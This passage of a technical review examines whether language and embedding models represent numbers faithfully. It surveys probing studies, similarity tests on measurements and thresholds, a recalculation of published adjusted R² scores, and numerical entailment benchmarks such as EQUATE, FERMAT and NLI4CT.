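and picks the number with the highest. Here x is the vector at the number's token, and training sets the matrix W and each wave's amplitude $a_k$, frequency $f_k$ and phase $\phi_k$. Across the layers of six models, the probe usually recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time. The numbers appeared in ordinary text as well as in sums, including recipes, legal dates and lists of medical codes.

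Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct models that were about to get a multiplication or division wrong, by pushing their internal vectors towards the wave pattern of the right answer. In the best cases this corrected 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, so the models seem to use the waves. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) cites evidence from Zhu and colleagues for a simpler code, in which language models encode integers along a line on a logarithmic scale. The two codes could coexist, with the line giving the rough size and the waves giving the exact value, although Kadlčík and colleagues treat the low accuracy of such linear decoding as evidence against the linear code.

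A probe can fail on a model that does represent numbers. OLMo 2 32B has no clear wave pattern and the wave probe did badly on it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it must represent the numbers in some form that the probe can't read. Štefánik and colleagues say that they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so their "universal" should not be taken to include OLMo 2 32B.

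Many embedding models start from large language models like these, so it is tempting to conclude that their sentence vectors also contain exact numbers. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- The probes read the vector at the number's own token, and Štefánik and colleagues did not test pooled vectors.
- Most of the scores below 80% came from the first and last layers, and sentence embeddings normally come from the last.
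- The models had been trained to generate text. Contrastive training changes the vectors afterwards, and it has little reason to preserve the waves.

Their experiment closest to last-token pooling tested whether a probe could recover every token of a two- to six-token number from the vector at its last token. The probe recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for a token five positions back. A dose in the middle of a long prescription may be much further than that from the final token, although attention could in principle carry the information there.

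Even if pooling preserved the waves, closer numbers would not necessarily have more similar embeddings. In a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, 5 and 15 are at the same point, while 5 and 10 are at opposite points. A probe can combine several waves to work out the number, but cosine similarity only adds up how closely the two embeddings match on each wave.

### Embeddings of bare numbers and measurements

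Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, probed the flagship text embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, using bare numbers as the texts. A linear model reconstructed decimals between 0 and 1 with an R² of at least 0.96. For positive and negative integers with magnitudes up to 10²⁰, the lowest R² was 0.48, from Google's model.

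Davies and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between the vectors lies along the single direction with the most variation. If the embeddings recorded only the value, along a straight line, the share would be 100%. For the decimals, it was between 3% and 29%. So even when a text is just a number, most of the difference between two vectors lies in other directions, and the cosine depends on all of them. The high R² deserves some caution, because they don't mention testing on held-out numbers, and a linear model with thousands of weights can fit a small sample almost perfectly.

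Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether weighting the coordinates differently would make similarity track measurements better. For 24 embedding models, they took a short phrase such as "5 meters" as an anchor, ranked other phrases by similarity to it, and compared this ranking with the true order of distances. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Cosine similarity averaged 33. They then trained a linear probe on the absolute difference between two vectors at each coordinate, so that it could give more weight to those that track the measurement. The average rose only to 36. The largest gain was 12 points, for e5-large-v2, while several models got worse, and none exceeded 52.

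Opitz and Michail conclude that poor weighting of the coordinates isn't the main problem. That seems right for this kind of comparison, but it doesn't follow that the value is missing. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is the value plus some nuisance quantity, such as an effect of spelling, and the second is the nuisance quantity alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the value exactly. Now take three made-up texts:

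| Text | Value | Nuisance | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | (5, 0) |
| B | 5 | 40 | (45, 40) |
| C | 45 | 0 | (45, 0) |

The absolute differences are (40, 40) for A and B, (40, 0) for A and C, and (0, 40) for B and C. The true distances are 0, 40 and 40. If identical vectors have distance 0, any weights that get A–C and B–C right put A and B 80 apart, although their values are equal. A probe that decoded each value before subtracting would get all three distances right. An embedding can therefore have high linear decoding scores and a τ of 36, and a repair that reweights the coordinates of a finished embedding may achieve much less than one that extracts the value first.

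### An adjusted R² above 1

In a sentence such as a prescription, a number shares the embedding with other words, a problem that tests on bare numbers avoid. Deng and colleagues probed embeddings of whole sentences such as "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220." They trained a linear regressor on 70% of the answer embeddings from their search test and used it to predict the numbers in the other 30%. The scores, which also appear in the EACL 2026 version of the paper, range from 1.01 for several large models to 4.98 for the small MiniLM. They conclude that numbers are easier to decode from encoder-based models than from LLM-based ones. Because the LLM-based models did better in the search test, they also question whether probing measures numeracy reliably.

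These scores can't support that ranking. The ordinary R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of always predicting the mean ȳ:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

It can't exceed 1, and it is negative if the probe does worse than the mean. Deng and colleagues report the adjusted version, which includes a penalty for the number of predictors p, here the number of dimensions in the embedding. For n items it is

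$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

The adjustment is meant for a model scored on the data it was fitted to, where extra predictors always appear to help. A held-out test set already exposes overfitting, so the adjustment isn't needed there. The adjustment also requires more items than predictors. When p is larger than n − 1, the denominator is negative and the adjustment raises the score instead of lowering it. The increase grows as the predictions get worse, which is how a score can reach 4.98.

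Solving for the ordinary R² undoes the adjustment:

$$R^2 = 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{adj}})\,\frac{n-p-1}{n-1}$$

This calculation needs n, the number of test items, which Deng and colleagues don't state. Their dataset has 1,000 questions with two answers each, so a 30% test set would contain 600 answers if they embedded both and 300 if they embedded one per question. MiniLM's score exceeds 1, which with 384 dimensions is possible only with fewer than 385 test items. This rules out 600 and is consistent with 300. For RoBERTa, with 768 dimensions and a published score of 1.25, the fraction is −469/299, and R² is about 0.61.

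The last column below is a recalculation that assumes 300 test items, and Deng and colleagues did not publish these values. The ranges in brackets allow for rounding in the published scores where it matters:

| Model | Dimensions | Published adjusted R² | Recalculated R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Encoder-based* | | | |
| MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 4.98 | −0.13 |
| finance-embeddings | 768 | 1.99 | −0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 768 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
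| MPNet | 768 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 768 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| *Built on large language models* | | | |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 1.03 | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.73) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 1.02 | 0.75 (0.68 to 0.81) |
| Linq-Embed, SFR-Embedding, e5-mistral, NV-Embed-v2 | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.87 (0.81 to 0.94) |
| *Commercial* | | | |
| Fin-E5 | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.87 (0.81 to 0.94) |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 1.03 | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.90) |

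The published ranking largely reverses. The two models with the highest published scores now have the lowest, both worse than predicting the mean, and the models with the lowest published scores move close to the top. The conflict between the probe and the search test also disappears, because models built on large language models now tend to do better on both.

The recalculated values are still a poor way to rank the embeddings. With 700 training items and 768 dimensions, an ordinary linear regression can fit the training data exactly, and its predictions for new items tend to be least stable when the number of items is this close to the number of dimensions. The four models with 768 dimensions have values ranging from −0.55 to 0.80, and some of that spread may come from the regression rather than the embeddings.

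The high scores may also overstate how well the probe reads numbers from the vectors. The probe can guess part of the answer from the topic, since a percentage stake in a company is usually a smaller number than a high price-to-earnings ratio. Running the same probe on the sentences with their numbers removed would show how much of the score comes from topic alone, but Deng and colleagues report no such control.

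With those reservations, the correction strengthens the case that an embedding can contain a number that hardly affects search. In Deng and colleagues' search test with ordinary integers, the five models with an R² of about 0.87 picked the right answer only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An R² of 0.87 still leaves a typical error of about 36% of the standard deviation. If the numbers were spread evenly from 1 to 999, that error would be about 100, small enough to distinguish 50 from 900 but not 5 from 50. A probe trained to predict the logarithm of the number would be a better test for doses, because 5 and 50 are as far apart on a log scale as 50 and 500.

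## Tests of whether changing a number changes the similarity

Search engines normally rank texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, without a probe to extract numbers. The direct test is therefore to change a number in a text, keep every other word the same, and compare the similarities.

### Edits that change only the number

Modi (2025), in *How AI Text Embedding Models Misunderstand Language*, reports a cosine similarity of 0.97 between "The investment returned 2% annually" and the same sentence with 20%. A price range of $50 to $100 and a price of exactly $101 scored 0.98. These are a practitioner's informal tests of three models, and a cosine of 0.97 means little by itself because models spread their scores differently. As a rough comparison, removing all the spaces from a sentence, which leaves its meaning intact, lowered the similarity to 0.82, a larger drop than the tenfold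 change in the return caused.

Such high cosines do most harm when a program compares them with a fixed cutoff. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system that answers analysts' questions about company data and stores the answers for reuse. A simple cache would return an old answer whenever a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Questions that differ only in the time period have nearly identical embeddings, so someone who asks about one quarter could get another quarter's figures, with no sign of a mistake. The PayPal system therefore uses embedding similarity only as a first filter, then checks that the two questions match in other respects, such as the entities they mention.

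When a program ranks results, a cosine of 0.97 for the wrong dose is harmless if the right dose scores 0.98, so the more informative tests are based on the order of the scores.

### Do closer numbers have more similar embeddings?

In 2024, after a user asked whether its embedding model could tell that 9.11 is smaller than 9.9, Jina AI embedded the bare numbers from 1 to 100 and plotted the cosine similarity of every pair against the gap between them. On average, similarity fell steadily as the gap grew, but pairs 25 apart scored anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. This trend was much weaker when the hundred numbers started at 376, went up in thousands or had decimals. Similarity also spiked at gaps that were multiples of ten, which Jina AI tentatively attributed to the tokenizer.

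The company was more impressed by the results for dates and times, where similarity mostly fell as the gap grew but spiked at 30 or 31 days and at 60 minutes. A model that compared only spelling would produce the same spikes, because the dates 2024-08-15 and 2024-09-15 differ in one character, and times exactly an hour apart have the same minutes and seconds. Nearby dates also share most of their characters, so the overall decline is weak evidence that the model understands dates.

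Opitz and Michail ran a much larger test of this kind in September 2026, using the same 24 models as in their probing experiment and measurements of length, mass, volume and time. They compared each measurement with two others and counted how often the one closer in value also had the higher cosine similarity to it. The models averaged 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from 63% for embeddinggemma-300m to 75% for multilingual-e5-large-instruct. Their average Kendall's τ was 36, slightly above the 33 for cosine in the probing experiment, which used smaller held-out samples.

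Durations did marginally better than the other quantities, with an average τ of 37 against 34 for mass, the worst. The range of numbers mattered more:

| Durations in seconds | Average τ | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 27.6 | 17.0 | 40.0 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 41.1 | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| 1 to 100,000, widely spaced | 44.6 | 13.1 | 75.7 |
| −100 to 100 | 37.1 | 6.7 | 55.8 |
| Scientific notation | 34.6 | 13.0 | 58.9 |

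The smallest numbers, from 0 to 10, have the lowest score. This range includes halves as well as whole numbers, and the models tend to group numbers by format. In both models that Opitz and Michail examine closely, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, "2.5 seconds" is more similar to "7.5 seconds" than to "3 seconds". The same happens with meters, kilograms and liters, which gives the similarity heatmaps a checkerboard pattern.

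Larger models had no clear advantage. The Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters ranked 69%, 70% and 69% of the pairs correctly. The older all-mpnet-base-v2, which is far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model, ranked 72% correctly.

### The same quantity in other units or in words

"1 meter" and "100 centimeters" are the same length, so their embeddings should have a cosine similarity close to 1. Opitz and Michail plotted the similarity for many pairs of equal quantities in different units, and no combination of units stayed near 1 at every size. The best was seconds with milliseconds in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, at about 0.9. In all-mpnet-base-v2, the similarity between equal quantities dropped sharply as the quantities grew.

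Even the 0.9 is hard to judge, because the plots contain only equal quantities. A score of 0.9 for "2 seconds" and "2,000 milliseconds" would be good if "2 seconds" and "2 milliseconds" scored 0.7, but bad if they scored 0.95. Opitz and Michail argue that an embedding model should place "2 kilometers" nearer to "2000 meters" than to "2 meters". That comparison would test conversion better than the scores for equal quantities alone.

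Number words were also a problem for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which rated "nine liters" as dissimilar to every volume written in digits. Even "nine liters" and "9 liters" had comparatively low similarity. The older all-mpnet-base-v2 was mostly better at matching number words to digits.

### Similar spelling or similar value?

The checkerboard led Opitz and Michail to suspect that the models respond to how numbers are written. To test this, they took 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000 and compared the cosine for every pair with the difference in value and with the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. They also calculated this distance in tokens instead of characters.

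For 19 of the 24 models, cosine similarity correlated more strongly with one of the spelling measures than with value. The gap was largest for embeddinggemma-300m, with a τ of 52 for spelling and 3 for value. Some of this could come from mixing integers with five-place decimals, which differ greatly in length, but character spelling also had the higher correlation in all 24 models among pairs of integers alone, with an average τ of 43 against 25 for value. Some of the correlation with value may also come from spelling, because numbers such as 500 and 501 are close in both.

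If similarity followed spelling, a tenfold overdose (50 mg instead of 5 mg) would count as a smaller change than a one-milligram difference (50 mg instead of 49 mg), because "5" and "50" are one edit apart, while "49" and "50" are two edits apart.

### EmbedNum-1K

Many search queries ask for values above or below a limit, rather than values close to a given number. Deng and colleagues built a dataset called EmbedNum-1K to test whether similarity reflects such limits. They started with 4,966 finance questions, each paired with a database query, and kept the 545 whose query contained a greater-than or less-than sign, exactly one number and no dates. A language model then wrote a reversed version of each question, for example by changing "above 200" to "below 200". The final set has 1,000 questions, half of each type.

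The language model also wrote the right and wrong answers, which differ only in the number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the right answer gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 220 and the wrong one 180. The original numbers are integers from 1 to 999. Deng and colleagues made 17 more versions of the dataset with numbers in other formats, such as decimals and percentages.

Accuracy averaged 54% across the 13 models and all 18 formats, where guessing would give 50%. The encoder-based models averaged 51%, and the open models built on large language models averaged 56%. With 1,000 questions, guessing would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so many of the individual scores could be luck. On the original integers, Deng and colleagues found that only finance-embeddings and Qwen3-Embedding-8B were clearly above chance, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was borderline.

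The averages hide a large effect of format. In the table below, the two commercial models count only towards the last column:

| Numbers like | Encoder-based (5) | Built on LLMs (6) | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 (original) | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 51.6% | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| 77 | 51.0% | 53.7% | 52.5% |
| 3035 | 50.2% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| 8.3 | 50.8% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 52.1% | 68.4% | 61.6% |
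| 8% | 52.9% | 64.7% | 59.7% |
| 8000 | 50.7% | 50.7% | 50.5% |

The advantage of the LLM-based models comes almost entirely from numbers with a single non-zero digit. On numbers like 0.8, they lead the encoder-based models by 16 points, and NV-Embed-v2 reaches 74.2%, the best score in the study. On the original integers they lead by half a point, and on four-digit integers they have no lead. The cause of the advantage is unclear because the two groups differ in size as well as design. The LLM-based models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the encoder-based ones have at most 125 million.

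### A preference for larger numbers

The scores near 50% don't come from random choices. On the original integers, gte-Qwen2-7B got 67% of the "above" questions right and 35% of the "below" questions. Deng and colleagues present this as a difference in difficulty and warn that models may be less reliable for some comparisons. Counting how often the model chose the larger number is more revealing. It did so for 67% of the "above" questions, where the larger number is the right answer, and for 65% of the "below" questions, where it is the wrong one.

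The same conversion for some of the other models, from accuracies in whole percentages, gives:

| Model | Chose the larger number, "above" | Chose the larger number, "below" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 67% | 65% | 2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 64% | 61% | 3 |
| MPNet | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 59% | 54% | 5 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 48% | 46% | 2 |
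| finance-embeddings | 49% | 43% | 6 |

The difference in the last column measures how much the question affects the choice, and a perfect model would score 100. Because the two types of question are equally common, this difference is always twice the amount by which overall accuracy exceeds 50%. The 13 models averaged 51.9% accuracy on the original integers, so changing the question from "above" to "below" changed about 4 choices in 100.

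For gte-Qwen2-7B, changing the number changes the similarity in a fairly consistent direction, but the word specifying which direction the user wants has little effect. In a search for patients on less than 20 mg, such a model could do worse than chance because it would tend to rank the higher dose first. Eleven of the 13 models did better on "above" questions. SimCSE-BERT and finance-embeddings leaned the other way, so not every model ranks larger numbers higher.

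One explanation is that these models weakly encode size, and "below" fails to reverse the resulting preference for larger numbers. Another is that they match spelling. People tend to choose round limits, and a number just above a round limit often shares its first digit. "220" is one edit away from "200", while "180" is two edits away, so a model that matched spelling would prefer 220 for both types of question. Spelling can't account for every item, because for a limit of 15%, a 5% stake is closer in spelling than a 20% stake. Repeating the test with limits such as 199 would help to separate the two explanations. Neither 220 nor 180 is spelled much like 199, but 180 has the same first digit, so a preference for 220 based on spelling should shrink or reverse, while one based on size should remain.

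### Which changes of format help

Accuracy is lower on numbers with more significant figures, which Deng and colleagues compare to the way people struggle with long numbers. Significant figures can't fully explain the results, though, because accuracy also varies among numbers that have only one. It averages 61.6% for numbers like 0.8 and 50.5% for numbers like 8000. Adding zeros at the end lowers accuracy, from 55.9% for numbers like 8 to 54.9% for those like 80 and 51.9% for those like 800. Adding zeros right after the decimal point also lowers it, from 61.6% for numbers like 0.8 to 58.3% for those like 0.08 and 56.3% for those like 0.008. Length seems to matter as well as precision, but neither explains why accuracy is higher for numbers like 0.8 than for numbers like 8.

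Deng and colleagues also conclude that models interpret 8% and 0.08 differently. The average gap is small, with 59.7% accuracy for percentages and 58.3% for decimals, but it is larger for some models. Each version of the dataset uses the same format for the question and its answers, so the test can't show whether a search for 8% would find a document that gives the figure as 0.08.

Writing numbers as words raised NV-Embed-v2's score on integers of up to four digits from 54% to 57%, one of the largest gains, but lowered text-embedding-3-small's from 52% to 50%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also scored 57% with words, and no model scored higher, so the change seems to help too little to be worth making.

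A test with currencies also suggests that longer numbers are harder for the models. Deng and colleagues converted the amounts in their data into dollars, euros, yen and yuan at fixed exchange rates. Accuracy averaged 53.5% in dollars and 50.2% in yen, and Linq-Embed's accuracy dropped from 56.2% to 51.1%. A yen is worth much less than a dollar, so the same amount usually takes more digits in yen, and the models do worse on longer numbers anyway. Deng and colleagues describe the difference as sensitivity to the currency unit, but isolating the unit's effect would require keeping the digits fixed and changing only the name of the currency.

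Models performed poorly when numbers were scaled up or down by a factor of 10³⁰. Most scored close to 50%, and the best scored 55.9%.

Training on financial text didn't help much either. All the questions were about finance, but Fin-E5, a version of e5-mistral trained further on finance, averaged 54.0% over the 18 formats, compared with 54.8% for e5-mistral. Fin-E5 scored 3 points higher on numbers with a percent sign, which are common in financial writing, but a gap of that size could be chance.

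### Does the surrounding text hide the number?

To test how much context matters, Deng and colleagues put every integer from 1 to 1,000 into the same long sentence about a shareholder and measured the cosine between neighbours, such as 500 and 501, in Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The cosines clustered near 1 for the full sentences and were lower and more varied for the bare numbers. We would expect this pattern from dilution, but the high similarity isn't an error in itself, because shareholdings of 500 and 501 are almost the same. Comparing 5 with 50 would better test whether context hides differences that matter.

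Their second experiment bears more directly on accuracy. They cut "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" down to "Which number is above 200?" and reduced the answers to bare numbers. They report that models generally improved, but only models built on large language models gained more than a point:

| Model | Full sentences | Reduced context |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 50% | 48% |
| finance-embeddings | 53% | 50% |
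| SimCSE-BERT | 51% | 50% |
| MiniLM | 50% | 51% |
| MPNet | 51% | 50% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 51% | 57% |
| Linq-Embed | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53% | 57% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 52% | 57% |

Context probably hides some usable information in gte-Qwen2-7B and NV-Embed-v2, but apparently little in the encoder-based models. Removing the context is far from enough, since no model exceeded 57% even when almost only the number was left.

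In *TabEmbed*, Qiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed dilution when they added irrelevant text. They turned rows of tables into text, with one short sentence per column, and searched for rows that met conditions on a few of the columns. When they added 30 irrelevant columns to rows that had 15, a Qwen3 embedding model's MRR@10 fell from about 0.64 to below 0.55. Some of the conditions were about categories, so the drop isn't specific to numbers.

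### Are common numbers easier?

The evidence on whether models handle common numbers better is weaker than it first appears. Deng and colleagues estimated token frequency from vector length. In their September 2025 preprint, they treat shorter vectors as a sign of more common tokens, but in the version published in March 2026, they treat longer vectors as the sign, citing the same two earlier studies.

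Both versions describe very small and very large numbers as the common ones. But the preprint describes the vectors of mid-range numbers as longer, and the published version describes them as shorter, so at least one is wrong. In the published results, Linq-Embed, SFR-Embedding and e5-mistral score 3 or 4 points higher on the half of the numbers labelled common. If those labels are the wrong way round, the models score higher on the rare half. The gaps are small enough to be chance, and the other models show almost none, but the analysis can't support a conclusion about frequency until someone resolves the contradiction.

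### Does the model use the threshold?

A model could get a perfect score on EmbedNum-1K without using the threshold in the question. One answer is always above the threshold and the other below it, so choosing the larger number for "above" and the smaller for "below" is always correct. NV-Embed-v2's score of 74.2% on numbers like 0.8 may therefore show only that it associates "above" with larger numbers and "below" with smaller ones.

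Deng and colleagues also tested versions with 10 and 100 candidate answers, measuring what share of the top-ranked answers met the condition. Guessing would again score about 50%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored highest in both versions, with 53.1% for the top 2 of 10 and 53.4% for the top 5 of 100, so the poor results don't come from having only two answers to choose from. These versions don't test whether a model uses the threshold, because one that only sorted the candidates by size in the right direction would still rank correct answers first.

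Qiang and colleagues came closer to such a test in May 2026. For each query, such as "Age is greater than 25", they wrote 101 candidate texts with evenly spaced values and plotted each candidate's cosine similarity with the query. If a model uses the threshold, similarity should be low up to 25 and high above it. The curves for Qwen3-Embedding-8B mostly rose weakly or fluctuated. For "Score is greater than 0.5", the curve was flat in places and erratic in others. After the researchers trained the same model further on queries with numerical conditions, similarity rose abruptly near 25 and stayed high. A single vector can evidently represent a threshold, even if ordinary training doesn't teach a model to do this.

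The shape of these curves is better evidence than the number that Qiang and colleagues use to summarise them. They calculate Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation, between the cosine and whether the condition holds, and report values above 0.8 for many queries after the extra training. If the condition holds for a share p of the candidates and no two candidates have the same cosine, the highest possible value is about

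$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3\,p\,(1-p)}$$

When half the candidates qualify, the maximum score is 0.87 rather than 1, so a score above 0.8 is nearly perfect. But for a "greater than" query, a similarity that rose smoothly from the smallest value to the largest, with no step at the threshold, would also reach 0.87. That would be good enough for a search where every document has the same wording, but where the wording varies, a very large number could outweigh a better match on subject.

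## Reasoning benchmarks: does the failure reach conclusions drawn from text?

When a search engine ignores a number, the user may notice that the result is wrong, but the mistake is harder to catch when a program reads the text itself and reports only a conclusion, such as that a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Researchers test this kind of reasoning with a task called textual entailment, or natural language inference. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or could be either true or false (neutral).

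Whether a conclusion follows from a text can depend on a number. In an example from *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), the premise comes from election news and says a candidate has 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted. The hypothesis is that the candidate fails to get 50%. It follows if the precincts are of similar size, because winning every remaining vote would bring the candidate's total only to 48.2%.

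### EQUATE

EQUATE consists of five test sets, three with sentences from real sources and two made from school mathematics problems. Ravichander and colleagues tried nine existing models on them, all trained or tuned for entailment on a general collection called MultiNLI. The table compares their accuracy with that of always giving a set's commonest answer:

| Test set | Pairs | Source | Main kinds of reasoning | Commonest answer | Nine models |
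|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | Older entailment tests | Arithmetic, ranges | 57.8% | 47.0% to 68.1% |
| NewsNLI | 968 | CNN articles and their summaries | Rounding, ratios, ordinals, arithmetic | 50.7% | 56.0% to 72.8% |
| RedditNLI | 250 | Economics headlines | Ranges, rounding, arithmetic | 58.4% | 29.6% to 55.2% |
| Stress Test | 7,500 | Algebra problems | "More than" and "less than" | 33.3% | 21.8% to 36.9% |
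| AwpNLI | 722 | Arithmetic problems | Addition, subtraction and the like | 50.0% | 42.2% to 50.7% |

Averaged over the five sets, the nine models scored 0.7 points below a baseline that always gives the most common answer in each set, and only four of them beat it. The models scored 14 points above the baseline on NewsNLI and 13 points below it on RedditNLI, and these two differences nearly cancel out in the average. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because they had no access to information about which answer was most common in each set.

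The two synthetic sets are stronger evidence. In one AwpNLI premise, Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake. The right hypothesis is that he has 18 dollars left, and a wrong one gives another number close to 18. A model that ignored the numbers would give both hypotheses the same label and score 50%. Seven of the nine models scored between 50.0% and 50.7%. The Stress Test doesn't require a calculation. In a typical pair, the premise is that a company employs 100 men, and the hypothesis is that it employs fewer than 700. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, got 37% of these pairs right.

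### Representation, reasoning or shortcut?

A low score can have several causes. A model may lack a usable representation of the numbers, or it may represent 73 and 55 well but fail to subtract them. It may also have learned in training that it can usually get the answer without using the numbers.

There is good evidence that models use shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis, without the premise, still scored 53% on MultiNLI, which has three labels. On EQUATE, the same classifier scored 5 points lower than always guessing the most common answer would. Word overlap is another likely shortcut. In the Stress Test, the premise and hypothesis share nearly all their words, so a model that treated overlap as entailment would score about a third, which is close to most of the models' actual scores.

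Ravichander and colleagues also examined 100 errors on each test set, made by Q-REAS, a symbolic program published with EQUATE, rather than by the nine models. Q-REAS converts numbers to values before comparing them, so most of its errors come from reasoning or language. Even a perfect representation of numbers would not fix the following examples. Q-REAS compared the two people injured in an attack with the two people who carried it out. It failed to match suspects aged 16 and 17 with "two teens", which requires recognising the numbers as ages, knowing what a teenager is and then counting. It also missed units that the text leaves out, as in "killed four people and injured 80".

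To isolate the effect of numbers on neural models, Ravichander and colleagues also took entailed pairs from NewsNLI and changed a number in the hypothesis, for example from 79 deaths to 80, so that the pair became a contradiction. OpenAI's first GPT model labelled 72% of the original pairs correctly but only 51% of the changed ones. The researchers concluded that it relied on wording instead of numbers.

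Their figures suggest a milder failure. They also report that 43% of the errors on changed pairs were "neutral" answers. If every changed pair was a contradiction, as their description implies, GPT answered "contradiction" for 51% of them, "neutral" for 21% and "entailment" for 28%. It had answered "entailment" for 72% of the originals. So a change from 79 to 80 usually affected its answer, and many of its mistakes were in interpreting the change. This is quite unlike an embedding in which the two sentences are nearly indistinguishable.

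### One problem, many notations

*FERMAT* (Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2023) separates notation from reasoning more cleanly. It tests arithmetic rather than entailment, but it keeps the wording of each question fixed while varying its numbers in 18 ways. One of its 1,111 questions is "A euro is 5 yens. How much is 25 euros?" Rewriting 5 as 5.0 or "five" leaves the problem and its answer unchanged, so any drop in accuracy must come from how the model handles the notation.

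The table shows two models of the FLAN family. The larger one had no extra training, and the smaller one trained further on 200,000 generated questions, all with numbers in digits:

| Numbers in the question | FLAN-XL, no extra training | FLAN-large, further trained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 25 (original) | 22.9% | 28.8% |
| 5.0 and 25.0 | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| five and twenty-five | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 6.7% | 33.9% |
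| 94 and 87 (random) | 4.8% | 24.1% |
| 2132 and 8146 (random) | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| 323,640 and 4,883 (with commas) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding ".0" to numbers more than halved FLAN-XL's accuracy, which is a failure of representation because the values stayed the same. Further training removed that weakness but didn't improve accuracy on number words, which the training questions didn't contain. The drop in accuracy for 2132 and 8146 is harder to attribute to representation, because multiplying them is also harder than multiplying 5 by 25.

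Even when the further-trained models had seen exactly the same calculation in training, they got fewer than half of the questions right. Sivakumar and Moosavi blame varied wording, since "another" and "increases" can both call for addition. Adding 100,000 more questions built from the same templates hardly helped a smaller FLAN model, while adding 100,000 that included new templates helped a lot. A single accuracy figure for "numerical reasoning" can hide these weaknesses, particularly when 95% of the numbers in the original questions have one or two digits.

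### Clinical trial reports

Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) built the medical counterpart, *NLI4CT*, from 1,000 reports of breast cancer trials. Experts wrote 2,400 statements about these reports, half true and half false. One statement requires a model to find every kind of cardiac event in a table of side effects, add up the cases in one group of patients and compare the totals. Other statements involve doses and frequencies, often in different units.

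BioBERT and BioMegatron, two models trained on biomedical text, had the best F1 score, 0.644. F1 here combines the share of a model's "entailment" answers that are right with the share of true entailments it finds. Always answering "entailment" would score about 0.67, so these results are poor, although BioBERT's accuracy of 64% was above the 50% expected from guessing. BioBERT's F1 was 0.588 on statements that involve numbers or comparisons and 0.686 on the rest. This division is rough, because Jullien and colleagues sorted the statements by whether they contained a number or a word such as "more" or "same".

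Shortcuts also make these scores hard to interpret. BERT scored 0.528 with the reports and 0.626 when it saw only the statements. It was evidently getting little or nothing from the reports, so its score is almost no evidence of whether it can read a dose.

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), the 2024 version of the test, adds controlled edits to the statements. If a trial protocol lasts 14 days, for example, the edited statement might say "2 weeks", which should not change the answer, or "3 hours", which should reverse it. Faithfulness is how often a model changes a correct answer when the meaning changes, and consistency is how often it keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same. The best F1 on the unedited statements was 0.80. GPT-4, without training on the task, scored 0.78 on F1, 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.78 on consistency.

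GPT-4 therefore missed few real changes and more often reacted to harmless ones. But only 276 of the edits meant to contradict the report were numerical, compared with 1,500 that reworded the statement, so the faithfulness score of 0.95 mostly reflects changes in wording. Replacing 14 days with "3 hours" is also much easier to spot than replacing 5 mg with 50 mg. Scores may already be near their ceiling, since volunteers who relabelled 100 of the original statements agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and systems in the 2023 competition had reached an F1 of about 0.85.

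A later result looks far worse. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) describes a patient with severely reduced kidney function who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement to be judged is that the treatment should improve blood sugar and protect the kidneys. The expected label is "contradiction", because the drug is unsafe for this patient. On ten items of this kind, six language models had an average accuracy of 0.04, and OpenAI's o3 scored zero.

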